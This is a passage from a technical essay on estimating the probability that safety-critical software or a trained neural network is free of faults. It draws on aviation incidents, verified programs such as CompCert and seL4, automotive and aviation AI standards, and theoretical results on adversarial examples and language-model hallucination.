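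The record also depends on which failures are blamed on software. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, quotes the Australian investigators' finding that a "design limitation" in the flight-control software had combined with a failure in an air-data unit. Two false spikes in the measured angle of the airflow, about 1.2 seconds apart, led the computers to react as if the aircraft were stalling.

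Rushby accepts that airliners have incidents in which software carries out poor requirements, and he attributes these to systems engineering. That is fair when judging the programmers and their standard, but not when estimating $p_{nf}$, because a limitation that lets one failing sensor unit injure passengers violates the application's safety requirements, whoever introduced it.

### Two programs with proofs

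CompCert and seL4 went further than DO-178C requires. Each has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets a precise specification.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. A bug in a compiler can put a fault into a program whose source code is right. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that if CompCert accepts a C program with well-defined behaviour, the assembly code it produces behaves in a way the C program allows. Yang, Chen and colleagues then tested CompCert and other compilers for their 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and looked for cases where the results disagreed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, at some point silently produced wrong code.

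CompCert's bugs, however, were all outside the code that had been proved correct. Some were in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not then cover. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number that an instruction can hold. The testers found no bugs in the optimising stages in the middle, where the other compilers had many. After the developers fixed the front end, the testers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time.

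The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps programs on the same machine from interfering with one another. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C are correct against an abstract specification. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort exposed another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

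Later attacks on seL4 tested both the proof and its assumptions. In a US defence research programme, professional attackers who controlled one virtual machine on an autonomous helicopter could not break out of it through the kernel. But in 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. seL4's C code was still correct, but its developers had to add a workaround for those processors because the hardware did not behave as the proof assumed.

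A $p_{nf}$ very close to one seems reasonable for the part of a program that a proof covers, but not for the first delivered version of the whole product. The early CompCert, for example, could miscompile valid programs. Both programs are also unusually small, with unusually clear jobs, so they provide little evidence about a large flight-control system.

### Where the serious failures came from

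The early Space Shuttle fault, which had a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the system started, was a fault in the code. In April 1981, shortly before the first launch, the backup computer could not synchronise with the four primary ones. John Garman, who worked on the software at NASA, explained the cause that year in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. A change to a time delay had made it possible for the primary computers to start slightly out of step with the clock they were supposed to follow. Because the failure occurred on the ground, it only delayed the launch. Engineers restarted the computers and the Shuttle flew two days later. A test team could have started the system 46 times and still had an even chance of never seeing the problem.

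Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Its guidance units ran software from the smaller Ariane 4, and one routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format. The developers had left that conversion unprotected because they believed the number could never grow too large, which was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion overflowed, both guidance units shut down, and the rocket swerved and disintegrated.

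The requirements had not been updated for the new environment. The official inquiry found that the specification for the guidance units did not include the new rocket's trajectory. Fault-free software stays fault-free in a new use only if the range of demands stays the same, and here it changed. The accident was also a failure of innocuity, because the routine aligned the guidance units before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

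The two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a function that pushes the nose down in certain manoeuvres so that the controls feel the way certification rules require. In Rushby's account, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the angle of the airflow and the measured g-force passed a limit. It later extended MCAS to gentler manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty airflow sensor could trigger it in ordinary flight. As far as Rushby could tell, the software met its requirements, and the fault was in the requirements. He thinks Boeing broke the practices for designing whole aircraft systems, which a separate guidance document covers, and did not break DO-178C.

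Bloomfield and Rushby list both Ariane 5 and MCAS as system failures, in which the components work as specified but the combination is dangerous. Such cases count against any claim that an aircraft is safe because its software passed a correctness check, but not against correctness checking itself.

Not every software defect on an airliner is severe enough to count as a relevant fault. In September 2026 the FAA was investigating a defect in some 737 MAX jets that could disengage automated guidance during an aborted landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). In October it cleared a navigation problem in the 737 MAX 10 because, according to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026), pilots remain in control when the problem occurs. Such a defect need not lower the $p_{nf}$ for catastrophic faults, provided the pilots do cope.

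### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched nose-down for four or five seconds. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft were affected. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive barring affected aircraft from carrying passengers until their operators had replaced or modified the elevator aileron computer, one of the computers that move the control surfaces.

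EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, keeps that requirement. It names the affected standard as L104 and allows a return to its predecessor, L103+. EASA describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue event, but the worst case it considers is an elevator movement beyond what the aircraft's structure can bear.

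The suspected trigger was a high-energy particle that changed a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory cell or processor. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil aviation body, reports elevated solar radiation at the time. But SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was in progress and considers a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system more likely. The particle's origin hardly matters for judging the software, because aircraft with the older standard fly through the same radiation.

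Designers know about such particles and can protect against them. Daniels helped to write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of each critical value, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection of this kind. He calls this a guess, and the US investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026. If he is right, a particle triggered the incident but the design of the update was at fault. It would still be unclear whether the programmers failed to meet a requirement or nobody had written one.

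The case makes it harder to derive a high $p_{nf}$ from the airliner record. Nobody died, so the record of no crashes stands. But if EASA's worst case is realistic, a fault of the most serious kind passed the scrutiny given to a flight-control computer and entered service on thousands of aircraft. It arrived in a software update. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the update was meant to protect against loss of control. The tens of millions of earlier flights did not reveal the fault because they used other versions of the software.

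### Turning the record into a number

Nobody has measured $p_{nf}$ directly. Doing so would require taking a set of programs that passed a given level of scrutiny and counting how many had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this count is impossible, because nobody can know that a past product was fault-free. At most, engineers know that it went through many kinds of examination and then ran for a long time without raising doubts.

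Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to argue for a value despite this. In the first, an organisation points to earlier products of the same process, with similar requirements and complexity, that have given no trouble. The new product may still be an anomaly, for example because it has an unusual new function. To handle the uncertainty about the earlier products, they propose claiming only that those products' probabilities of failure on demand were probably very close to zero, and applying that weaker claim to the new one.

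The second way starts from the share of faults that verification usually catches. Suppose programs of a certain kind contain ten serious faults before verification, and verification catches each with a probability of 99 per cent. If faults escape independently, the chance that none gets through is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. With a catch rate of 95 per cent, it is only 0.60. The result is therefore very sensitive to the catch rate, which is hard to know because engineers can calculate it only if they know how many faults were missed. The seL4 project is a rare case where a much stronger method, proof, followed a weaker one. The proof revealed what nobody could have known before it, that testing and early use had caught only 16 of the 160 defects eventually found. That testing was far lighter than DO-178C requires, so the 10 per cent figure is not evidence about airliner software.

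Rushby and colleagues proposed in 2014 to estimate $p_{nf}$ from two sources. They would ask certifiers their question about 100 imagined systems for each group of DO-178C objectives, such as the seven on low-level requirements. They would also count how many real systems had been in use without ever showing the corresponding kind of failure. A Bayesian belief net, a diagram of linked probabilities, would combine the results into a $p_{nf}$ for the whole standard. Finally, they would ask certifiers whether the completed model was plausible. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both sources have weaknesses, and the certifiers would get no more feedback on their guesses than other software assessors do.

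The combining step also requires very high confidence in each group of objectives. If there were ten groups and certifiers expected five systems in 100 to fail because of each one, the overall $p_{nf}$ would be about 0.60, by the same arithmetic as before. To reach 0.99, they would have to expect only about one system in 1,000 to fail because of each group, and it is doubtful that anyone can tell one in 1,000 from one in 100 by experience.

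There seem to be no published results from either experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby assume a confidence of 95 per cent when they explain the method in 2025, and Rushby assumes 90 per cent on his own page.

A rough calculation shows how much confidence the service record could support. If each program that passes the scrutiny has a probability $p$ of a clean record, then $N$ independently developed programs all have clean records with probability $p^N$. Being 95 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.9 requires 29 programs with no failures. The requirement rises to 59 programs for 0.95 and 299 for 0.99. The number of flights does not enter this calculation, because even a million flights by one program are evidence about that program only.

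If 30 independently developed flight-control systems had been in service long enough to count, and none had had a relevant failure, they would support a $p$ of just over 0.9. Counting the A330 of 2008 and the A320's L104 as failures lowers the figure to about 0.8. Including engine controllers, brakes and other critical programs might bring the total into the hundreds, but Strigini and Povyakalo said in 2013 that nobody had collected failure data systematically enough to compare similar products. All these figures are also somewhat high as estimates of $p_{nf}$, because a system with no recorded failures can still contain a fault.

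The record therefore supports a $p_{nf}$ of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for the most heavily scrutinised conventional software, if "fault" includes bad requirements. Even 0.8 is useful, because by the worst-case formula it gives about 94 per cent confidence that a system with a clean record will run without failure for as long again. A $p_{nf}$ of 0.93, which is above this range, is needed for 95 per cent confidence that the system will run without failure for ten times the length of its clean record.

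Even the lower figure depends on judgements about which programs to compare, which incidents to blame on software, and whether the next program resembles the earlier ones. An assessor who claims 0.99 needs evidence about the particular program, such as its small size, simple task or machine-checked proof. Raising the figure from 0.9 to 0.99 implies that this evidence makes a serious fault ten times less likely, and only expert opinion currently supports a reduction of that size.

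## What counts as a fault in a trained network

The estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 for conventional software applies to the claim that a program has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. A different claim about the same program would have a different $p_{nf}$. This is easy to overlook with flight software, because engineers agree on the safety requirements before anyone writes the code. For a trained network, $p_{nf}$ can be zero or close to one depending on the claim.

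### One network, several claims

Suppose a network labels the objects in images from a car's camera, and a controller brakes for anything labelled as a road user. Engineers test the network on 10,000 images and it labels 9,900 correctly, an accuracy of 99 per cent. Of the 100 errors, 97 confuse one kind of road user with another, such as a cyclist with a pedestrian. The other three label a shadow as a pedestrian.

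$p_{nf}$ is zero for the claim "the network labels every image correctly", because the test produced 100 counterexamples. It is also zero for "the car never brakes without cause", because of the three shadows. But it could still be high for "the car never fails to brake for a person in its path", because no error in the test would have stopped the car from braking for a person. The test does not show that it is high, since an assessor also needs evidence about all the images outside the test.

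Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as severity multiplied by frequency. If the claim fixes the severity, limiting the risk means limiting how often the system fails "with respect to the assured claim". Fault-freeness is the extreme case, in which the limit is zero.

A single missed pedestrian would reduce $p_{nf}$ to zero for that claim and that version of the network. The engineers could retrain the network, but retraining can change weights throughout it, so the new version needs its own $p_{nf}$. By contrast, an engineer who corrects the pressure limit in the shutdown program changes one line and can check that the rest is the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes early statistical work on how much of the old version's record can support the new one.

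Alternatively, the engineers could keep the network and narrow the claim, for example to daylight driving. This is legitimate if the car is never driven at night, but the new claim needs new evidence. Narrowing a claim to exclude every known failure will always leave it with no known failures, even if the network is unreliable.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that a reactor's protection software may be fault-free but rules this out for driverless cars. It argues that because these cars depend on imperfect machine learning and have already been involved in fatal failures, their probability of a fatality per mile must have a lower bound above zero. Strictly, those deaths show only that the versions involved were not fault-free. Extending the conclusion to later versions is a judgement about the technology. Doing so is reasonable for cars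 on public roads, but less clearly so for a vehicle with a much simpler task.

### The missing specification

To serve as a specification, "detect every pedestrian" would have to define, for every possible grid of pixel values, whether the image contains a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a definition. It would have to cover cases such as a life-size poster, a reflection in a shop window, and a cyclist who has just dismounted. Two careful people could disagree about an image in which only a shoe is visible behind a van.

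Developers supply examples instead. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a training set as interpolation points, which pair inputs with required outputs and from which the training procedure must derive everything in between. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as a hope that a network that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. A training set is a sample of the intended behaviour and does not define which other images are similar enough.

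The training set could itself serve as the specification, which would require the network to reproduce every training label. Engineers could check this completely by running the network on the whole set, but a network that passed could still fail to detect a pedestrian who wasn't in the training data.

Adding examples narrows the gap slowly. Rueß and Burton consider describing the operating conditions by $n$ yes-or-no features, such as rain, dusk or glare, and collecting examples of every combination. There are $2^n$ combinations, so 30 features give more than a billion. Approximate methods need fewer examples but leave some combinations without one.

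Conventional software can also have requirements that nobody wrote down. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room. The experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from smells and sounds as they walked around, which they could no longer do from the new room. Still, reviewers can normally search a conventional program's written specification for such omissions, whereas for a network they have to search a collection of examples.

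Shaw concludes that assurances about the results of generative AI can only be probabilistic. This seems right for claims about how a network will handle new examples, but it is too strong as a general rule for neural networks. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, and researchers have proved narrow properties of some such functions.

Rueß and Burton propose a way to obtain a more precise requirement. Let $S$ be the set of situations in which the car is safe. Engineers work backwards from the controller to find every description of the surroundings that would lead it to act safely. This set is the controller's *weakest precondition*, written $wp(\text{controller})(S)$. The perception network then has to satisfy

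$$\text{for every } x \in S:\quad \text{perception}(x)\in wp(\text{controller})(S).$$

For the braking system, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian would no longer be a fault, but reporting a clear road when either is in the way would be. The set of acceptable descriptions must in practice depend on the situation, since "road clear" is acceptable only when the road is clear. The requirement on the output is now precise, but someone still has to specify which camera images show a blocked road. Rueß and Burton call these initial ideas that need further development.

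### Faults and insufficiencies

The car industry has had to decide whether such shortcomings are faults. Its main standard for electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures and systematic failures such as those from software bugs. It assumes the intended function is safe. But a car with a camera-based system could have no malfunctions and still hit someone because low sun dazzled the camera or the training set had no people carrying large parcels.

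The international standards body ISO covers these cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which calls the cause a *functional insufficiency*. This may be an insufficiency of specification, where the required behaviour is incomplete or wrong, or a performance insufficiency, where the system isn't capable enough. The insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour when the vehicle meets a *triggering condition*, such as the low sun, much as a dormant fault causes a failure when a demand activates it.

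ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but treats the two separately because they need different countermeasures. An assessment of $p_{nf}$ must count a functional insufficiency as a fault if it can cause a failure of the relevant severity. Otherwise an assessor could report a $p_{nf}$ of 0.99 for a car that regularly failed to brake for people when the sun was low.

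ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), later applied the distinction to AI components. It lists "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" as separate sources of risk. One clause covers limiting output insufficiencies, and a long chapter covers datasets.

Both documents aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, and neither requires a system to be free of faults. ISO 21448 gives the example of a criterion of one accident per given number of kilometres, which limits the failure rate. A manufacturer could meet this criterion while admitting that the perception network has a $p_{nf}$ of zero.

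### What learning theory implies

Some researchers argue that broad claims about learned systems must fail however good the engineering is. The most general argument comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a program can generalise from examples. A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a trained classifier will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. More training examples make $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ smaller, but in general no finite number makes them zero.

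Some errors are also unavoidable within a given family of models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest error rate that any member of a family of classifiers can achieve. If that rate is above zero, no amount of training will produce a perfect member. The paper's example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it must predict "her" or "his" from the words "out of" alone. Those words are the same in both sentences, so its error rate on the pair is at least one half.

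This limit may be close to zero for a large modern network, which can represent far more functions than a trigram model. Results about the number of examples needed usually concern the worst case, and the actual task may be easier. The theory therefore shows that good performance on a sample does not establish that a network is free of faults, but it does not show that every trained network has one.

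An algorithm's error rate can fall to zero even if it never stops making errors, so a proof that errors become vanishingly rare would not be enough to show that a system is free of faults. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies idealised algorithms that learn to generate strings from an unknown language. It proves that for some collections of languages, an algorithm can bring its error rate to zero only if it is allowed to make infinitely many errors. Such collections must be uncountably infinite, so the theorem has little bearing on practical systems.

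### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that under certain conditions every classifier has them, however its developers trained it. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each scaled from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube, and suppose the classifier assigns no more than half the cube to that class. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give, the theorem says that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified point with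 probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If a region fills at least half the volume of a cube with many dimensions, almost all the remaining points are close to it. The points outside the class form such a region, so almost every point inside the class is near its boundary.

If the images are spread evenly through the cube, so that $U=1$, the probability is over 99 per cent for $\varepsilon=1$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a distance of 1 corresponds to changing each value by about a quarter of one per cent of its range.

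Real images are not spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Even if we assume only that every value in a class stays within half its range, $U$ is at least $2^{150{,}528}$. The theorem then guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 182, which means changing each value by nearly half its range, too much to count as a slight alteration.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region and the regions are well separated. They cite human vision as evidence that natural images may meet these conditions. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which no efficient algorithm of a broad class can find a robust classifier, even though one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it.

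Measurements leave the cause of adversarial examples unsettled. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that the geometric effect could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared versions of the same images at different resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space, contrary to what most of the inevitability theorems assume. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct, even for networks designed to resist them. The theorems therefore don't settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable for real images, but the experiments give no reason to expect a high $p_{nf}$.

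One version of the claim cannot hold without some assumption about the data. Rueß and Burton call a network globally resilient if no sufficiently small change to any input alters its output. But if an image labelled "pedestrian" is turned into one labelled "empty road" through a series of tiny changes, the label must change at some step, so no classifier that uses both labels can be globally resilient in the strict sense. A sensible claim has to be limited to images that could occur in use, which brings back the problem of specifying them.

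Shafahi and colleagues point out that their theorems need not apply to a classifier that may answer "don't know". Such a classifier could label only a small part of the cube, though an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. Whether abstaining helps depends on the rest of the system. A slow truck in a mine can stop whenever its network abstains, but a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft's elevator controller has to output something.

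### False statements by language models

Language models often produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on how often this happens for facts that follow no pattern, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

Their argument starts from a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in real text. If 20 per cent of the lunch facts in new documents never appeared in training, a calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to unseen statements. But nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so almost all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods.

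The share of unseen facts is not directly observable, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates it by the share of training facts that appear exactly once, written $\widehat{MF}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hallucination rate is then at least

$$\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With a billion documents and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is only about 0.0002.

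The proof assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala find no comparable statistical reason for errors about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. They also say that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compare generating text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. If $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors and $\text{err}_{iiv}$ is its error rate as a judge, then in the simplest case

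$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{iiv}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and $\delta$ now measures miscalibration. The bound applies to any kind of error, not only to errors about patternless facts.

The size of the bound hardly matters for $p_{nf}$. *Innovation* (2026) separates whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does, and a claim of fault-freeness depends only on whether it can. Kalai and Vempala make a much simpler observation that settles many cases. Language models commonly give every possible string, including false ones, a positive probability. If a system samples its answers from such a model without restriction, $p_{nf}$ for "never outputs a falsehood" is zero, even if falsehoods are so rare that no user ever sees one.

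Abstention can prevent faults here as well. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that could be fault-free because it uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had the initial training on text but no later correction. One obstacle is that developers have little incentive to teach abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing below the threshold loses points on average.

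A confidence threshold for answering would probably reduce errors, but a threshold of 0.9 still rewards an answer that has a 9 per cent chance of being wrong. Deciding whether to abstain is also a classification that the model can get wrong. Abstention supports a claim of fault-freeness only if the rule for abstaining is reliable, as it is for the fixed database.

The other reply is to limit the claim to serious faults. A model that invents birthdays may never recommend a fatal dose of a drug, and the lower bounds do not imply that it will. The bounds are relevant, however, if the dangerous error concerns a fact that follows no pattern, such as which antibiotic a particular patient is allergic to.

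### Which claims can have a value

An assessor can only estimate $p_{nf}$ for a claim that is definite enough to be true or false. Even then, the claim may have no realistic chance of being true:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The braking command always lies between zero and full braking | Well defined and possibly true | It concerns only the network's output |
| No change below a stated size alters the label of one particular image | Well defined and possibly true | It concerns only the network and that image |
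| The car never comes closer to the vehicle ahead than a stated formula allows | Well defined and possibly true | Distance and speed are measurable |
| The network gives every image in a large archive the label that people gave it | Defined but implausible | One mismatch refutes it |
| A base model answers every birthday question and is never wrong | Defined but implausible | Many birthdays are rare or absent in the training data |
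| No small change to any image alters its label | Defined but impossible | Labels must change somewhere |
| The network detects every pedestrian | Undefined | Nobody has specified which images contain one |
| The model never gives harmful advice | Undefined | What counts as harm depends on the user and the circumstances |

Some failures are obvious even when a claim is undefined. If a car runs over someone standing in plain view, nobody needs a definition of "pedestrian" to see that it failed. The claim can be refuted but not established, and a number such as 0.9 attached to it has no clear meaning. An assessor could replace it with a definite claim, for instance that a named panel reviewing the car's recorded images would never find a pedestrian the car had missed. This claim can have a $p_{nf}$, though few people would expect it to be high after a test with 99 per cent accuracy.

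Narrowing a claim also raises the question of whether the narrower claim is enough to establish safety. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a car never breaks the distance formula, and 90 per cent confident that a car which obeys the formula won't cause a serious collision. The assessor can then be at least 89 per cent confident that the car won't cause one. Proving that the car never breaks the formula would raise this figure only to 90 per cent, because it would still be uncertain whether obeying the formula prevents serious collisions.

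## Inspection of training and of internal mechanism

An assessor can read the shutdown program line by line and ask why each line is there. For a trained network, the assessor can examine the training that produced the weights or try to work out what the weights do. Either method would be a counterpart to extreme scrutiny if it could justify a high $p_{nf}$.

### The argument from understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any current examination of a network can support strong assurance, by which they mean failure rates of around $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such rates, so the remaining confidence has to come from "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. Engineers have to show that a specification meets the requirements in all circumstances, which means stating and justifying the reasons why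 it does. Training produces weights that worked on the examples without providing reasons why they should work elsewhere.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment to assembling the safety argument. Machine learning causes problems when engineers specify how the system will work and when they verify the result, because both steps depend on knowing how the component works. General-purpose models cause problems earlier, because the developer cannot analyse the hazards without knowing where other companies will use the model.

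The argument does not rule out weaker claims. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistical testing could be enough where a failure does little harm. They also accept that evidence about training can give some confidence. But they say it is hard to get the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs, because developers have limited control over what a network learns and can do little to review it.

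How much understanding an assessor needs also depends on the claim. Suppose the last operation in a braking network replaces any negative command with zero and any excessive one with full braking. An engineer who reads that operation can be almost certain that the command is always within the permitted range, without knowing anything about the millions of weights before it. The argument is strongest against broad claims, such as the claim that the car never fails to brake for a person in its path.

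### Trusting guards or trusting the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call their own approach the *dependability* perspective. It treats the network as an untrusted component and relies on guards, which are simpler components that check the network's behaviour during operation. They compare this with how engineers already handle bought-in software of uncertain origin. The *trustworthiness* perspective instead bases assurance on how developers trained, tested and analysed the network itself. Most real systems would fall between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the network.

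Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and say that attempts at the latter typically provide little credible assurance. They argue that further training of language models is bound to suppress harmful outputs imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects. If they are right, removing most of the defects would lower the failure rate, but $p_{nf}$ would stay close to zero until almost none were left.

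The best argument for assuring the model is that guards often need a model too. A guard for a self-driving car can apply well-understood rules about braking distances, but it also needs the positions of other road users. Guards that avoid machine learning tend to intervene late and abruptly, which Bloomfield and Rushby say may be unacceptable. They conclude that both perspectives are needed. So even in a system designed around guards, someone will have to judge how far to trust a particular perception network.

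The history of conventional software suggests another reply. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe the methods used to verify aircraft software as "quite elementary", mainly code reviews, static analysis (automatic checks of the code without running it) and testing. Nobody calculated from first principles that these methods would lead to a high $p_{nf}$. Confidence came largely from the service record of the programs that had passed them. A disciplined way of training networks could build up a similar record, even if nobody fully understood the results. This is a fair point, but an assessor can't use such a record until it exists.

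Researchers have unusually good access to a network. They can run it on any input, read every intermediate value, and alter any of them to see how the output changes. The obstacles to inspecting a network are its size and the lack of a design to compare it with, so better tools could in principle overcome them.

### What evidence about training consists of

Aviation has the most developed proposals for controlling how a network is made. The European regulator, EASA, calls its approach *learning assurance*. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS, which gives guidance for autonomous systems in general. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage contributes part of the safety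 argument.

Suppose a company wants a network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an aircraft's nose and outlines it on the pilot's display. The engineers first state what the network must do and the conditions in which it must do it, called the *operational design domain*. These would include the distance to the runway, the light, the weather and the kinds of runway surface. Everything later depends on this description because it determines which images are relevant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, reports that developers get no further guidance on how to define this domain, and proposes a method.

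The engineers then set requirements for the data. EASA (2026), in a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data represent the operating conditions. For the runway network, someone would count the images taken in low sun, on wet surfaces and at each distance, collect more where there were too few, and check a sample of the labels by hand. Labels are a common weak point because training needs so many examples that developers often use another AI system to label them.

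Next, the engineers divide the data into a set for training the network, a set for comparing alternative versions, and a test set that stays unused until the end. Under AMLAS, the developers should have no access to the test set. If they used it to pick the best of 50 versions of the runway network, the winner's score would be partly due to luck and would overstate how well it handles new images. Images from the same landing also have to go into the same set, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network could do well on one by having trained on the other.

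During training, engineers record the data, program, settings and random numbers used, so that they can say exactly which process produced which weights. They then check how well the trained network performs within the operational design domain, generalises to new images and withstands disturbances. EASA ran a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for these checks and for judging whether a dataset is complete.

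The last stage is to put the trained network on the aircraft's hardware. ED-324 arranges the whole process as a W made of two Vs. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that the second V starts from a description of the finished model that omits training details such as the learning rate, and must preserve what the model computes.

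Conventional scrutiny works well in the second half. The description lists every multiplication and addition, so it is a precise specification, and engineers can trace each line of the aircraft's code back to it. They can reasonably claim a high $p_{nf}$ for the statement that the aircraft computes the same function as the trained model. The first half lacks a link between the function and the task of finding runways.

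Controlling the training data can sometimes supply part of this link. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that must not discriminate by race. Removing race from the data is a weak safeguard, because the network may use a substitute such as the applicant's postcode. They prefer to keep the field and assign race at random, so that it carries no information during training. An assessor then has a reason to expect the network to ignore that field. But the postcode is still in the data, so random assignment does not obviously prevent indirect discrimination either. Developers who build on a ready-made language model lack even this control, because someone else chose its training data.

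### What the standards claim

None of these documents was a binding standard for trained networks in aircraft at the beginning of December 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Released for comment in June 2026 |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025, not yet adopted |
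| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026 |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 as voluntary guidance |

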